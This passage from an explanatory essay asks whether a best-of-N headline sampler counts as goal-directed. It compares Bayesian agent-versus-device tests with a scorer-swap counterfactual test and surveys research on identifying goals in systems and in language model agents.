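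The device hypothesis can be any model that assigns probabilities to outputs, including a generator. For T headlines of which k are questions, the generator assigns the observed sequence a probability of 0.1^k × 0.9^(T−k). The agent hypothesis is that the site publishes a question except when it errs. Averaging evenly over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, gives the sequence a probability of 1/((T + 1) × C(T, k)), where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k headlines from T. The probability that the site is an agent is the sequence's probability under the agent hypothesis divided by the sum of its probabilities under both hypotheses.

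At N = 1, a typical set of 100 headlines contains 10 questions, and the probability of "agent" is 7%. At N = 2, it contains 19 questions and the probability is 79%. At N = 3, it contains 27 questions and the probability is over 99.9%.

So a sampler that fails to publish a question 81% of the time probably counts as an agent pursuing questions, because the error rate ε can be anything from 0 to 100%. An agent with an 81% error rate is strange, but modeling the sampler that way predicts its 19% question rate better than modeling it as a generator that produces questions 10% of the time. The method therefore in effect detects whether there is any selection at all.

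Fixing the error rate ε in advance gives a stricter test. The log odds then change, on average, by the difference between the two forecasts' log scores. In the long run, they favor the agent hypothesis when N is at least 7 for ε = 10%, or at least 11 for ε = 1%. These are the log-score crossovers for scorer forecasts of 90% and 99%. Fixing ε is better for testing whether "it will publish a question" is a reliable prediction, while leaving it open is better for checking a suspicion that a supposedly unselected feed is being filtered.

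### Does an accurate forecast show that the system has a goal?

All these measures score a goal description higher when it fits what the system did, and a fitting goal is easy to invent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that a system's behavior is the only optimal one for some goal and environment if and only if the system always responds to the same history in the same way. A program that prints the same headline every day meets this condition, so its behavior is the only optimal one for some goal and environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that almost any system can count as goal-directed or not, depending on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

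The scorer's ranking is fixed before anyone looks at the headlines, so the goal can't have been invented to fit the sampler's output, but the match could still be a coincidence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the flow, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. The paper criticizes the method of Orseau and colleagues because it is based only on what a system actually does, and so could wrongly classify the rock as an agent. It instead defines an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions affected the world differently.

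This suggests a scorer-swap test, which replaces the scorer while keeping the generator, prompts and N the same, then checks whether the outputs shift toward what the new scorer ranks highly. Suppose one site runs best-of-10 with the click model that favors questions, and another publishes single draws from a language model that writes questions 65% of the time. Both sites publish questions equally often, so a measure based only on that trait can't distinguish them. If the click model is replaced with one that ranks every question last, the first site publishes a question only when all ten candidates are questions, which happens about once in ten billion runs. The second site has no selection step, so it still publishes questions 65% of the time.

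The best replacement scorer is usually one that reverses the original ranking, because this works for any generator. The winner's average percentile in the original ranking falls from N/(N + 1) to 1/(N + 1), or from 91% to 9% at N = 10. At N = 1 it stays at 50%. A scorer that favors something rare is a poor replacement. If the generator writes a limerick once in 10,000 draws, a best-of-10 sampler whose scorer ranks limericks highest returns one at most 0.1% of the time, and someone could wrongly conclude that the scorer has no effect on the output.

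The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to imitate best-of-N, so its weights already reflect the scorer. Swapping the scorer after training doesn't change the model, but swapping it before training would have produced a different one. Kenton and colleagues draw this distinction for thermostats, which they count as agents only when the design process is included. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools, the existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built a different one had they known.

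A sampler that passes the scorer-swap test is following its scorer, but it may not be pursuing clicks. One could test for that by leaving the scorer alone and changing the readers. If readers grow tired of headlines phrased as questions, a site that ranks headlines by measured clicks will publish fewer of them, while a site with a frozen click model will keep publishing as many as before.

Even a successful swap leaves some doubt about what the original scorer favors. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that a goal is hard to distinguish from a slightly more specific one, such as wanting cheese from wanting this piece of cheese now. If nearly all the generator's questions are short, the published headlines fit "prefers questions" and "prefers short headlines" about equally well. An engineer can settle this by giving the selection step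 a long question and a short statement and seeing which it returns. Such experiments are harder on most AI systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavior can in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, including perfectly optimal behavior and an observer who can design the test environments. The paper considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for language model agents.

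Another option is to look inside the system, but this may not help when the goal has no separate location. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. A best-of-N sampler is easier to inspect because its scorer is a separate component.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows only how well a particular model fits a system, and does not reveal a goal as an objective property of that system. An instrumentalist, who follows Dennett in treating goals as tools for prediction, can accept this and still use the scorer-swap test to check whether the goal description predicts well when circumstances change. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require more than predictive success. They would call a system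 an agent only if its internal workings are consistent with holding beliefs and acting optimally on them.

A forecaster can use the result of a scorer swap without deciding whether the sampler really has a goal. If the site keeps its present click model, the forecast is the same for the best-of-10 sampler and the language model that writes 65% of its headlines as questions. If the editor installs a new click model next month, only the sampler's headlines will change, so the forecaster needs to know which system the site runs.
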